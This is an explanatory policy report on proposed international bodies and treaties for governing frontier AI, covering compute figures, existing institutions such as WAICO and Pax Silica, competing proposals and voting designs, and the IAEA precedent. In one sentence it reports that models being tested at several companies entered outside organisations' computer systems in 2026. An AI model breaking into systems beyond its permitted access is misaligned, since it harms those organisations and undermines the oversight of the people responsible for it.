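# An international body of the leading AI powers and a treaty requiring transparency on AI use

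## What is advanced AI, who builds it, and which international bodies already deal with it?

Governments, AI companies and scholars have proposed an international organisation to govern the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of them model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A related idea is a treaty that would require states to disclose which AI systems they use, who uses them, for what purposes and under what human oversight. This is called use transparency. It differs from the more familiar kind of disclosure, in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model.

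As of early December 2026, neither the organisation nor the treaty exists. States have set up several weaker bodies, most of them less than two years old, and any new organisation would have to define its role in relation to theirs.

### Frontier models, weights and compute

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes AI systems as machines that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or actions, with varying degrees of autonomy. This description covers spam filters as well as chatbots. Proposals for an international body mostly concern general-purpose models, which can perform or adapt to a wide variety of tasks, and especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As more capable models are released, a model can drop out of the frontier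 category within a year or two while people are still using it.

A developer makes such a model by training it. The model begins as a very large set of more or less random numbers, called weights. A training program runs enormous quantities of text, images and computer code through the model, adjusting the weights a little at each step so that the model predicts the material better. Further rounds of training reward the model for good answers or completed tasks. The finished model is a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run it. Running it to get answers or actions is called inference. An agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with the tools available to it, and it needs inference at every step.

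Both activities consume compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres mostly supply. The unit for counting it is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Researchers estimate the size of a training run with a rule of thumb: about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Take an imaginary model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Its training needs roughly

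6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Inference takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, or 10¹² FLOP per token for the same model. A single answer therefore uses very little compute compared with training. But a popular service handles trillions of tokens, and after about 45 trillion this model would have used as much compute in answering people as in training. The same chips can generally do either job. Engineers call each job a workload, and training and inference workloads look much alike from outside the building.

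### Who has the computing power

Very few organisations can afford to train the most advanced AI models. The United Nations panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. All other countries, including India, Japan, Britain, the Gulf states and the 27 members of the European Union (EU), share the remaining 10% or so. Companies in the United States and China also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

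The estimate covers only the 500 largest machines, and it shows where computing power is concentrated. The users may be elsewhere, since a firm in Munich can rent chips in Virginia. Europe looks stronger in a second count. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, draws on University of Oxford research, which found that the United States, China and the EU together account for over half of the world's most powerful data centres. India has at least five and Japan at least four. Only 32 countries host any data centres of the kind needed to develop advanced AI, and more than 150 have none.

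The two sets of figures are compatible, because one is a count of sites and the other is a total of computing power. Together, they suggest that Europe has a fair number of data centres with comparatively little computing power in them. Ownership further weakens the position of Europe and India. According to the ITU figures, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, so a data centre in India or Europe may well be controlled by an American company.

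A few countries outside the leading pair control critical inputs that the leaders need for AI chips. In the Netherlands, for example, ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. Most countries have nothing comparable. The United Nations panel concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, and that most UN members depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

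### Why national rules stop at the border

A government can order a company on its territory to hand over documents, send officials into its offices and seize its assets if it refuses. It needs the other state's help to do any of this to a company abroad. But it can set conditions for access to its own market, and the EU has gone furthest in doing so. Its AI Act applies to anyone who offers a system in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU has delayed the obligations for "high-risk" systems by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

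Market access gives the EU real influence, but only over those who want to sell there. A developer can withhold a model from European customers, or use it internally for months before selling access. Foreign armies and intelligence services sell nothing in Europe, and the AI Act exempts military and national security uses even within the EU. These are rather large gaps for a treaty about what states do with AI.

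Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable chips can run the model in any country, and no later rule can recall the copies. Harm from AI also crosses borders. During 2026, models being tested at several companies entered the computer systems of outside organisations.

A government with control over the source of a model, by contrast, can affect access to it abroad. When the US government held back the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, foreign governments had no say. Many US partners have since sought reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, according to participants in a closed-door discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues. The United States could in principle legally require most frontier developers to report. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 instead set up a voluntary framework, under which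 developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.

### Promises and checks

States that want to know about AI systems outside their control have to reach an arrangement with the states that host them. It matters both whether the arrangement is binding and whether anybody checks compliance, and people often confuse the two.

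A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. States normally sign a treaty first and ratify it later, which means they formally consent to its obligations. The treaty enters into force once the conditions in its text are met, typically a minimum number of ratifications. A voluntary commitment, such as a summit declaration or a code of conduct, carries only political weight, and a state that ignores it breaks no law. However, even a binding treaty may require its members to do little more than pay their dues and attend meetings.

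Disclosure means that a party hands over information about itself. A declaration is a state's formal statement, under a treaty, of its facilities, equipment or activities. Verification means that other states or an inspectorate check that declarations are correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to check. If a state declares ten data centres, inspectors who visit all ten can establish whether the descriptions are accurate, but not whether there is an eleventh. Some agreements deliberately leave out verification. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measure" for an exchange of information or notice that aims to reduce suspicion, usually without inspection.

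Tanner and colleagues record a discussion in which participants complained that they could see too little of how frontier companies manage risk internally. Participants suggested separating what the public should see from what should go only to institutions and evaluators. A treaty on AI use would face the same choice, but with state secrets instead of trade secrets.

### The bodies that exist

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites an inventory of more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI governance in some way. Six arrangements come closest to the subject of this report.

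| Body | Members | Start | Legal force | Right to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | August 2025 | Advisory; makes no policy prescriptions | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states; companies, researchers and civil society also attend | First session July 2026 | Forum for discussion | None |
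| International network of AI safety institutes | Ten founders: Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | November 2024 | Voluntary technical cooperation | None of its own; member institutes may test models under national arrangements |
| G7/OECD reporting framework | Developers that choose to report | February 2025; update May 2026 | Voluntary | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding signatories in July 2026; 38 founding members by November | Agreement signed July 2026; organisation still forming | Treaty | None among its announced functions |
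| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June 2026 | December 2025 | Non-binding declaration | None announced |

On this evidence, none of the six can compel a state or a company to disclose what it does with AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is not one of the six, is a binding treaty. The six lack this power for different reasons, and a future body could build on some more easily than on others.

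The two UN bodies have the widest membership and the least authority. The General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025 to carry out a promise in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted the year before (Onmanorama, 2026). Its members serve three-year terms, independent of any government or company, and plan a fuller report for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The United States and China have about 90% of the compute in the largest machines but supply only a tenth of the experts, with two members each. India has one member and EU countries have ten. The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. That restraint probably helps to keep American and Chinese scientists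 working together. It also means that the panel relies on what others have published or volunteered, and the panel itself says that evidence on AI tends to arrive too late to be used.

The panel reports to a meeting called the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, companies and civil society. The United States sent a working-level delegation. In more than 1,500 written submissions made beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building (help with acquiring skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first, a split that any treaty negotiator would also face. Transparency and human oversight also scored highly. Tanner and colleagues find it odd that the panel has a three-year remit while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in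 May 2027.

The network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate advanced models, comes closest to having technical competence. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Its access depends on these agreements. Membership of the network does not give the Kenyan or Japanese institute the right to examine an American model or see American test results. China and India were not among the network's founders.

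The reporting framework has a narrower purpose. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies began in 2023, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs it. Developers of advanced AI answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Participation is voluntary, and the answers are not verified. The framework has little to do with what governments use AI for. An update in May 2026 added data sources. The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, the next month, with AI executives as guests, but their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

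### Two newer groupings, around Beijing and Washington

WAICO is the only body in the table based on a treaty open to states. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, with its seat in Shanghai, to promote "international cooperation and global governance" of AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to 千龙网's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

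China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify. He still described the organisation as in preparation, according to 曹 and 孙's report for the state news agency, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

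So WAICO has the legal form that a disclosure treaty would need, but its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities. A Chinese state television report, carried in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), describes a platform for exchange and cooperation that will place no unnecessary restrictions on any country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves a little room, and the agreement contains rules on decision-making, so the members could in theory agree on reporting duties later, though nothing China has announced suggests that they plan to.

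Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to measure how WAICO differs from its rivals. They scored fifteen institutions and instruments on how much each emphasizes certain principles, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2.0, the two UN bodies (coded as one) 0, the safety institutes −1.0 and the G7 process −1.5. The researchers also counted how many of five institutional features each had: a charter, a budget, a permanent staff, decision-making rules and a settled membership. WAICO had one, the lowest score. The study dates from June 2026, before the signing, so the second score is already out of date. The first relies on a founding statement, which is broader than negotiated law. Neither problem affects the study's main observation that WAICO admits any sovereign state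 regardless of its values, whereas the Western-led groups mostly take values into account.

Western specialists have been less impressed. Speakers at the July discussion said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments, and that it had no Western members and few African ones. The remark about Africa is hard to reconcile with the ten African founders in the Reuters count.

The same specialists criticised Pax Silica, the American counterpart, and several asked what it had to offer without a public framework or roadmap. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Ten countries signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, in November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel,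 Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, says the declaration is meant to strengthen efforts against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

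Pax Silica has one practical project relevant to verification. American officials plan a digital platform to establish the origin of semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals and speed their shipment, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. If it worked and spread, the participating governments would have better records of where AI chips go, which an inspectorate could use to look for undeclared data centres. The records would not show how the chips are used after delivery, and China, the second-largest holder of compute, is outside the scheme.

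Several participants in the July discussion feared that WAICO and Pax Silica together would harden the division of AI governance into two blocs. That has not fully happened yet. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in Washington in late June 2026, and three weeks later its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

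## What international bodies have been proposed, and who would sit on them?

Kazakhstan could join both groupings because neither requires much of its members. Proposals for more demanding bodies multiplied in 2023, and Maas and Villalobos reviewed forty-nine of them in *International AI Institutions*. Most proposals model the body on an existing organisation, such as the UN's climate panel or its civil aviation agency. They differ on who the members should be, what the body could make them do, and what event would trigger its powers, though several include no trigger.

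### Four models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight tasks that might need to be done internationally, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and sorts them into four possible institutions. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so people from the leading companies were part of this discussion early on.

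A Commission on Frontier AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would bring experts together to establish what is known about AI's opportunities and risks. The scientific panel that the UN created two years after this proposal comes close to the model, and it too is meant to inform policy without prescribing any. Ho and colleagues expected such a commission to struggle because research on the dangers of advanced AI was thin compared with the 14,000 scientific papers behind the climate panel's latest assessment. If governments nominate the experts, the lack of settled findings also leaves the commission with little protection against national interests.

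An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards for the most capable models, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could be as light as the Paris climate agreement, under which states report on themselves. A stricter model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which checks whether a country has adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The strictest would be inspections of data centres, modelled on the IAEA's. Ho and colleagues thought each step would make agreement harder to reach. They also thought the organisation's scope would be hard to set. Because billions of people use AI, it would have to confine itself to the models that pose global risks, but a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next.

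The third institution, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or build advanced systems and share access to them, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, supplies vaccines to poorer countries. Access could also reward states that accept safety rules. But general-purpose models have dangerous uses as well as beneficial ones. A system that can find and repair weak points in a country's power grid could also help someone attack it. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude some of the states that most want to join. Access alone may also not be enough for poorer countries, which may need training, infrastructure and local firms that can put a model to use.

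An AI Safety Project would be a joint research laboratory on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics centre, with its own engineers and compute. Its researchers would need to study AI companies' best models, and the companies would worry about the models being copied. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the firms where their work has the most effect.

Ho and colleagues expected some of these functions to merge and did not claim that their grouping was the best one. For a treaty on AI use, the governance organisation is fairly clearly the best fit of the four. A commission could publish what states volunteered, but only the governance organisation, with its monitoring function, could receive declarations and act if one was missing. Most of the later proposals are versions of it.

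### Certifying states

Robert Trager, a political scientist and one of Ho's co-authors, worked out a version that needs few foreign inspectors. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave the companies inside them to national regulators.

A handful of states would found the organisation and agree minimum standards. The organisation would then certify each state that had rules meeting those standards and enforced them. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified places, and they could also stop exporting specialised chips to those places. Both bans could be conditions of certification, so that a member that broke them would lose its certificate. Each state that joined would then increase the trade that outsiders lost.

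This sort of pressure has precedents. Ho and colleagues note that states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. Many countries also follow the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force without being full members.

How much the trade ban would hurt depends on who imposes it. If the United States were a founder, a country without a certificate could lose its supply of American chips. If the United States stayed out, the members would have to give up goods made with American AI, and they would probably suffer more than the Americans. The same is true of China, to a lesser degree. Leading powers could therefore use certification to get others to follow, but it would do little to constrain the leading powers themselves. Certification also becomes harder to apply as companies use AI to write ordinary software, because few goods may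 soon have a supply chain without AI.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the report, Trager, Kreps and Harack exclude from the plan systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expect to need a different approach. This gap matters for transparency on AI use because those are the uses that other states would most like to know about.

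### OpenAI's three versions

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, proposed an international body in stages during 2026. On 13 May, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. He compared the body to the IAEA and said it could grow out of links between the American testing centre and other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). China was not a founder of the institutes' network, so linking them would not by itself bring China in.

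Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others in the *Financial Times* at the start of July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), its main tasks would be to set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The forum would combine three of Ho's four models, and it could put pressure on states because those that broke the rules could lose access to the technology. Altman also wrote that the forum could restrain the laboratories and "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing".

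By 21 September, OpenAI was asking the US government to use its testing centre and similar organisations to work with other countries on "global technical standards for frontier AI". The standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026).

None of the three statements, as reported, assigns seats or votes or specifies a trigger. American leadership could mean anything from chairing the body to holding a veto, and the difference would presumably matter to Beijing. Enforcement is also unsettled. Altman's sanction would depend on countries needing access to American models, and a country that makes good models of its own can do without them, as China already largely can. The forum would probably have the most leverage over countries that buy their AI from American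 companies, which include much of the world but not China, the second-largest AI power.

### An agency without the two giants

About four days after Altman's article, Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist in Southampton, replied to it in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). Both are former members of the UN's advisory body on AI. They conceded that a US-led forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but objected that Altman had not mentioned the UN. They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that is independent, based on science and globally representative.

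The agency would keep a global evidence base and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also help governments learn to regulate and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall name no event that would trigger its creation, because they argue that governments should build it before a crisis.

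They think a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies should start and build legitimacy over time, because waiting for every country to agree would mean paralysis. Membership would therefore be less universal at first than the phrase "globally representative" suggests. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries with both the interest and the capacity. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but don't think either should be able to delay the start.

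The coalition could plausibly share evidence and train regulators, since neither task needs the consent of the largest developers. Reporting on frontier risks would be harder, because the coalition would learn about American and Chinese models only what the developers or the two governments chose to share.

Something like Chesterman and Hall's coalition formed, at least nominally, on 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint appeal that other leaders also signed. The signatories ask companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross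 certain capability thresholds.

That last clause contains a trigger, but the appeal does not define the thresholds or specify what the assembled states could decide. The signatories have promised only to "explore" an institution and are not bound to join one.

Sources differ on how many countries signed the appeal. The official list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the list covers 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21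 countries plus the Commission from the version on the Dutch government's website. The extra country may be Finland counted twice, or a late addition, since the appeal remained open to other leaders.

Whichever figure is right, the countries that did not sign matter more. Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Russia is not on the official list either, so none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council supported the text at its launch. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed as countries. The Netherlands, the home of ASML, is the only signatory with control over a critical input. Kazakhstan signed this text too.

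### Two treaties with a compute threshold

Two proposals from safety researchers go much further into detail, and both use training compute, counted in FLOP, as the trigger.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a conditional AI safety treaty. Once a training run passed a set size, the developer could continue only if the model and the company passed their audits. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues say it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

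Scholefield and colleagues leave it to the institutes to set the threshold. The earlier proposals they reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so the strictest would cover training runs ten thousand times smaller than the most lenient would. Training the imaginary model with 500 billion weights from the previous section would take 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above all of these thresholds. Some of the earlier proposals would allow only a joint international laboratory to carry out the largest training runs. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption.

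Britain's AI safety institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that testing methods are immature. The institutes would therefore be using uncertain evidence from audits to stop projects worth billions. They would also be national bodies, and an institute may be able to get deep access and the necessary security clearances only for models developed in its own country. American officials would then examine American models, and everyone else would have to accept the result. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though other researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

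The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, wants no one to build it until researchers know how to make it safe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join.

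The halt would begin as soon as the agreement took effect. Its limits are numerical:

- The agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Further training of an existing model may use at most 10²³ FLOP.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

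Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed and would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations, so a large secret training run on unmonitored chips would be very slow. But they could pass 10²² in about a week, so enforcing the lower limit would depend more on developers' honesty. The agreement would also prohibit some research, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute each year. People could keep using existing models.

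Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead and useful future systems, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and give governments powers they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they think the chance is real. Readers who put the risk much lower will find the plan far out of proportion. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, a position close to that of people who do not share their fears at all.

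### A club or a body for everyone?

These plans differ fairly clearly on membership. Scher and colleagues would start with two states, and the plan by Scholefield and colleagues requires the same two. OpenAI would have the United States lead, while Chesterman and Hall would start with almost any other members.

The case for a club starts with the concentration of computing power. If the United States and China agreed on a rule and enforced it at home, it would cover most frontier training from the first day, which no vote of the other 191 UN members could achieve. Members of a club also have fewer others to keep secrets from. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an early proposal for an international AI organisation, observes that states guard information on technologies this important. Finally, Maas and Villalobos note that groups such as the G7 can often move faster than others.

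But the G7 moves quickly, on their account, because its members are already somewhat aligned. A council of the United States and China would be smaller and far less aligned. The two countries could certainly meet at short notice, but the record of like-minded groups doesn't show whether they would agree on anything.

Critics also say that a club would leave countries outside it free to keep developing AI, and Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody restrained the rest, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They cite research suggesting that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, within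 reach of many more countries. They reply that the United States and China are influential enough that they could persuade nearly all other countries to join. Members would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, while outsiders would face sanctions and lose their supply of chips. This is believable for most states, less so for Russia. Either way, the plan works only if nearly every country joins, which supports the critics' objection to a club.

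Any version of the body would need a special arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which China would not accept as an ordinary member state. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories.

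A club's lack of legitimacy is harder to fix later. Chesterman and Hall argue that countries that build no frontier models should have a say in the rules, because AI will reshape their schools, hospitals and labour markets. A defender of the club can answer that a rule which prevents a catastrophe benefits everyone, including countries that had no vote on it, but those countries may disagree. Ho and colleagues warn that a club can find it harder to enlist other states later, and since July 2026 those states have been able to join WAICO instead. Guey and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the Western clubs accept a small membership to stay cohesive, while WAICO accepts thin common principles so that it can include more countries.

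Critics usually object that universal bodies are slow and settle for whatever the most reluctant member will accept. A framework convention is one way to address this. States first sign a broad treaty with general duties, as they did on climate change, and then add protocols with precise duties, though in practice only some states may join them. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Maas and Villalobos favour this approach but recommend that the treaty list its protocols in advance, with dates for negotiating them, so that states do not stop at the general duties.

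Some scholars would build neither. Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, expect rivalry and the work of ratification to prevent any new treaty body in the near term. They would strengthen the existing patchwork, in which different states join different initiatives and non-binding agreements can lead to firmer ones. Cihon and colleagues, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), had already concluded that a fragmented system has drawbacks but also benefits, because competing forums can experiment. Scholefield and colleagues reply that the risks are too severe, and cross borders too easily, for voluntary arrangements. Klein and Patrick wrote in 2024, and several years later nobody in the patchwork can demand information from a state. That weakens their case somewhat, though no treaty body has appeared either.

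Which states need to join depends on what the treaty covers. A limit on training is worthless without the United States and China, but it can begin with very few others. A treaty on use needs the leading powers and many other states, because of what they all do with AI. A government can put AI into its police force or army with published weights and a modest number of chips, so having a large data centre is a much weaker test of which states need to join.

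### Seats and votes

Most of the proposals don't include voting rules, which determine who can block a decision. The draft by Scher and colleagues does. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Each could also veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. That body's director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The two members could invite other states to join the discussion, and could add them to the council later. Only council members would pay for the regular budget.

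Neither power could be outvoted, and neither would probably sign without that guarantee. But each could also block an inspection of itself, because the council has to approve special inspections based on suspicion. Scher and colleagues partly address this problem by letting each power keep gathering intelligence and checking compliance in its own way.

Drafters can instead place a small council inside a wider assembly. In one such design, every party has one vote in an assembly that sets policy and the budget. A council of 15 handles inspections and technical limits. Five of its seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, with a fair geographic spread. No member has a veto. The council seeks consensus on changes to technical limits, and votes if it has found none after 24 hours.

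The table compares these rules with those of a plain assembly, supposing that every member votes.

| Design | Votes needed to act | Fewest members that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Council of the US and China, by consensus | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Council of 15, on inspections and most other matters | 8 of 15 | 8 |
| Council of 15, on appointing or removing the director-general | 10 of 15 | 6 |
| Assembly of 193 states, by majority | 97 of 193 | 97 |
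| Assembly of 193 states, by consensus | 193 of 193 | 1 |

The five permanent members would have reserved seats but no veto, so the ten elected members could outvote them. The ten could order an inspection of an American data centre even if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all voted against it, and they could choose the director-general on their own. A permanent seat would still be useful, because its holder would always hear the discussion and see the papers, but it would give no control over decisions.

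The great powers would object that states with almost no frontier computing would be giving orders to those that have nearly all of it. A supporter can reply that inspections are not much use if only the state under suspicion can order them, and that the United States and China would each gain a way of inspecting the other. The design also treats the middle powers unevenly. Britain and France have permanent seats because of the outcome of the Second World War, while India, the most populous country, would have to win election for every term. The EU as such would have no seat.

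Giving every member a veto avoids these quarrels but makes agreement harder as membership grows. Suppose, as a simplification, that each member accepts nine proposals in ten and decides independently of the others. Two members would then both agree 81% of the time, fifteen would all agree about 21% of the time, and 193 would almost never all agree. Real governments vote in blocs, so the decline would be less steep, but consensus still suits a council of two much better than a large one. Washington and Beijing therefore have a reason to be slow about admitting others to the council that Scher and colleagues propose, since each new member would bring another veto.

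Votes could also follow computing power, roughly as votes in the International Monetary Fund follow financial weight. By the UN panel's estimates, the United States would have 75% of the votes, enough to pass any ordinary resolution alone. China, with 15%, could block a decision only if the rules required a majority above 85%. If the required majority were between 85% and 90%, either country could block any decision, and the two together could pass one without support from any of the other 191 members.

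## How far does the comparison with the IAEA hold?

Proposals for an AI body often cite the IAEA because its inspectors enter sensitive plants around the world with the governments' consent. Those governments got something in exchange, and the terms took about fifteen years to settle.

### Help in return for inspection

In the 1940s the United States kept nuclear technology almost entirely for military use. It relaxed this policy in the 1950s, when it realised that shutting out private firms would leave it behind, according to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower suggested that the major nuclear powers make materials and technology available to an international agency, for peaceful use and under safeguards, according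 to EBSCO's *International Atomic Energy Agency Begins Operations*.

Negotiations took four years, with the world split between two hostile blocs. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) reports that a conference in New York approved the agency's statute in October 1956 and that seventy states signed it on the 26th. The encyclopedia article *The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* notes that most of the amendments the conference adopted came from countries without nuclear technology. The statute took effect on 29 July 1957.

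At first, the IAEA could check only the plants and materials that a state agreed to submit, often because a supplier insisted on it. That changed with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty let five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties renounced nuclear weapons and, under Article III, must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises every party's right to civilian nuclear technology.

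The IAEA existed for more than a decade before most states had to accept its inspections. Chesterman and Hall, who want a coalition to start an AI agency now and widen it later, could cite this as support. But during that time France and China tested their first bombs, in 1960 and 1964, and the IAEA had no power to stop them.

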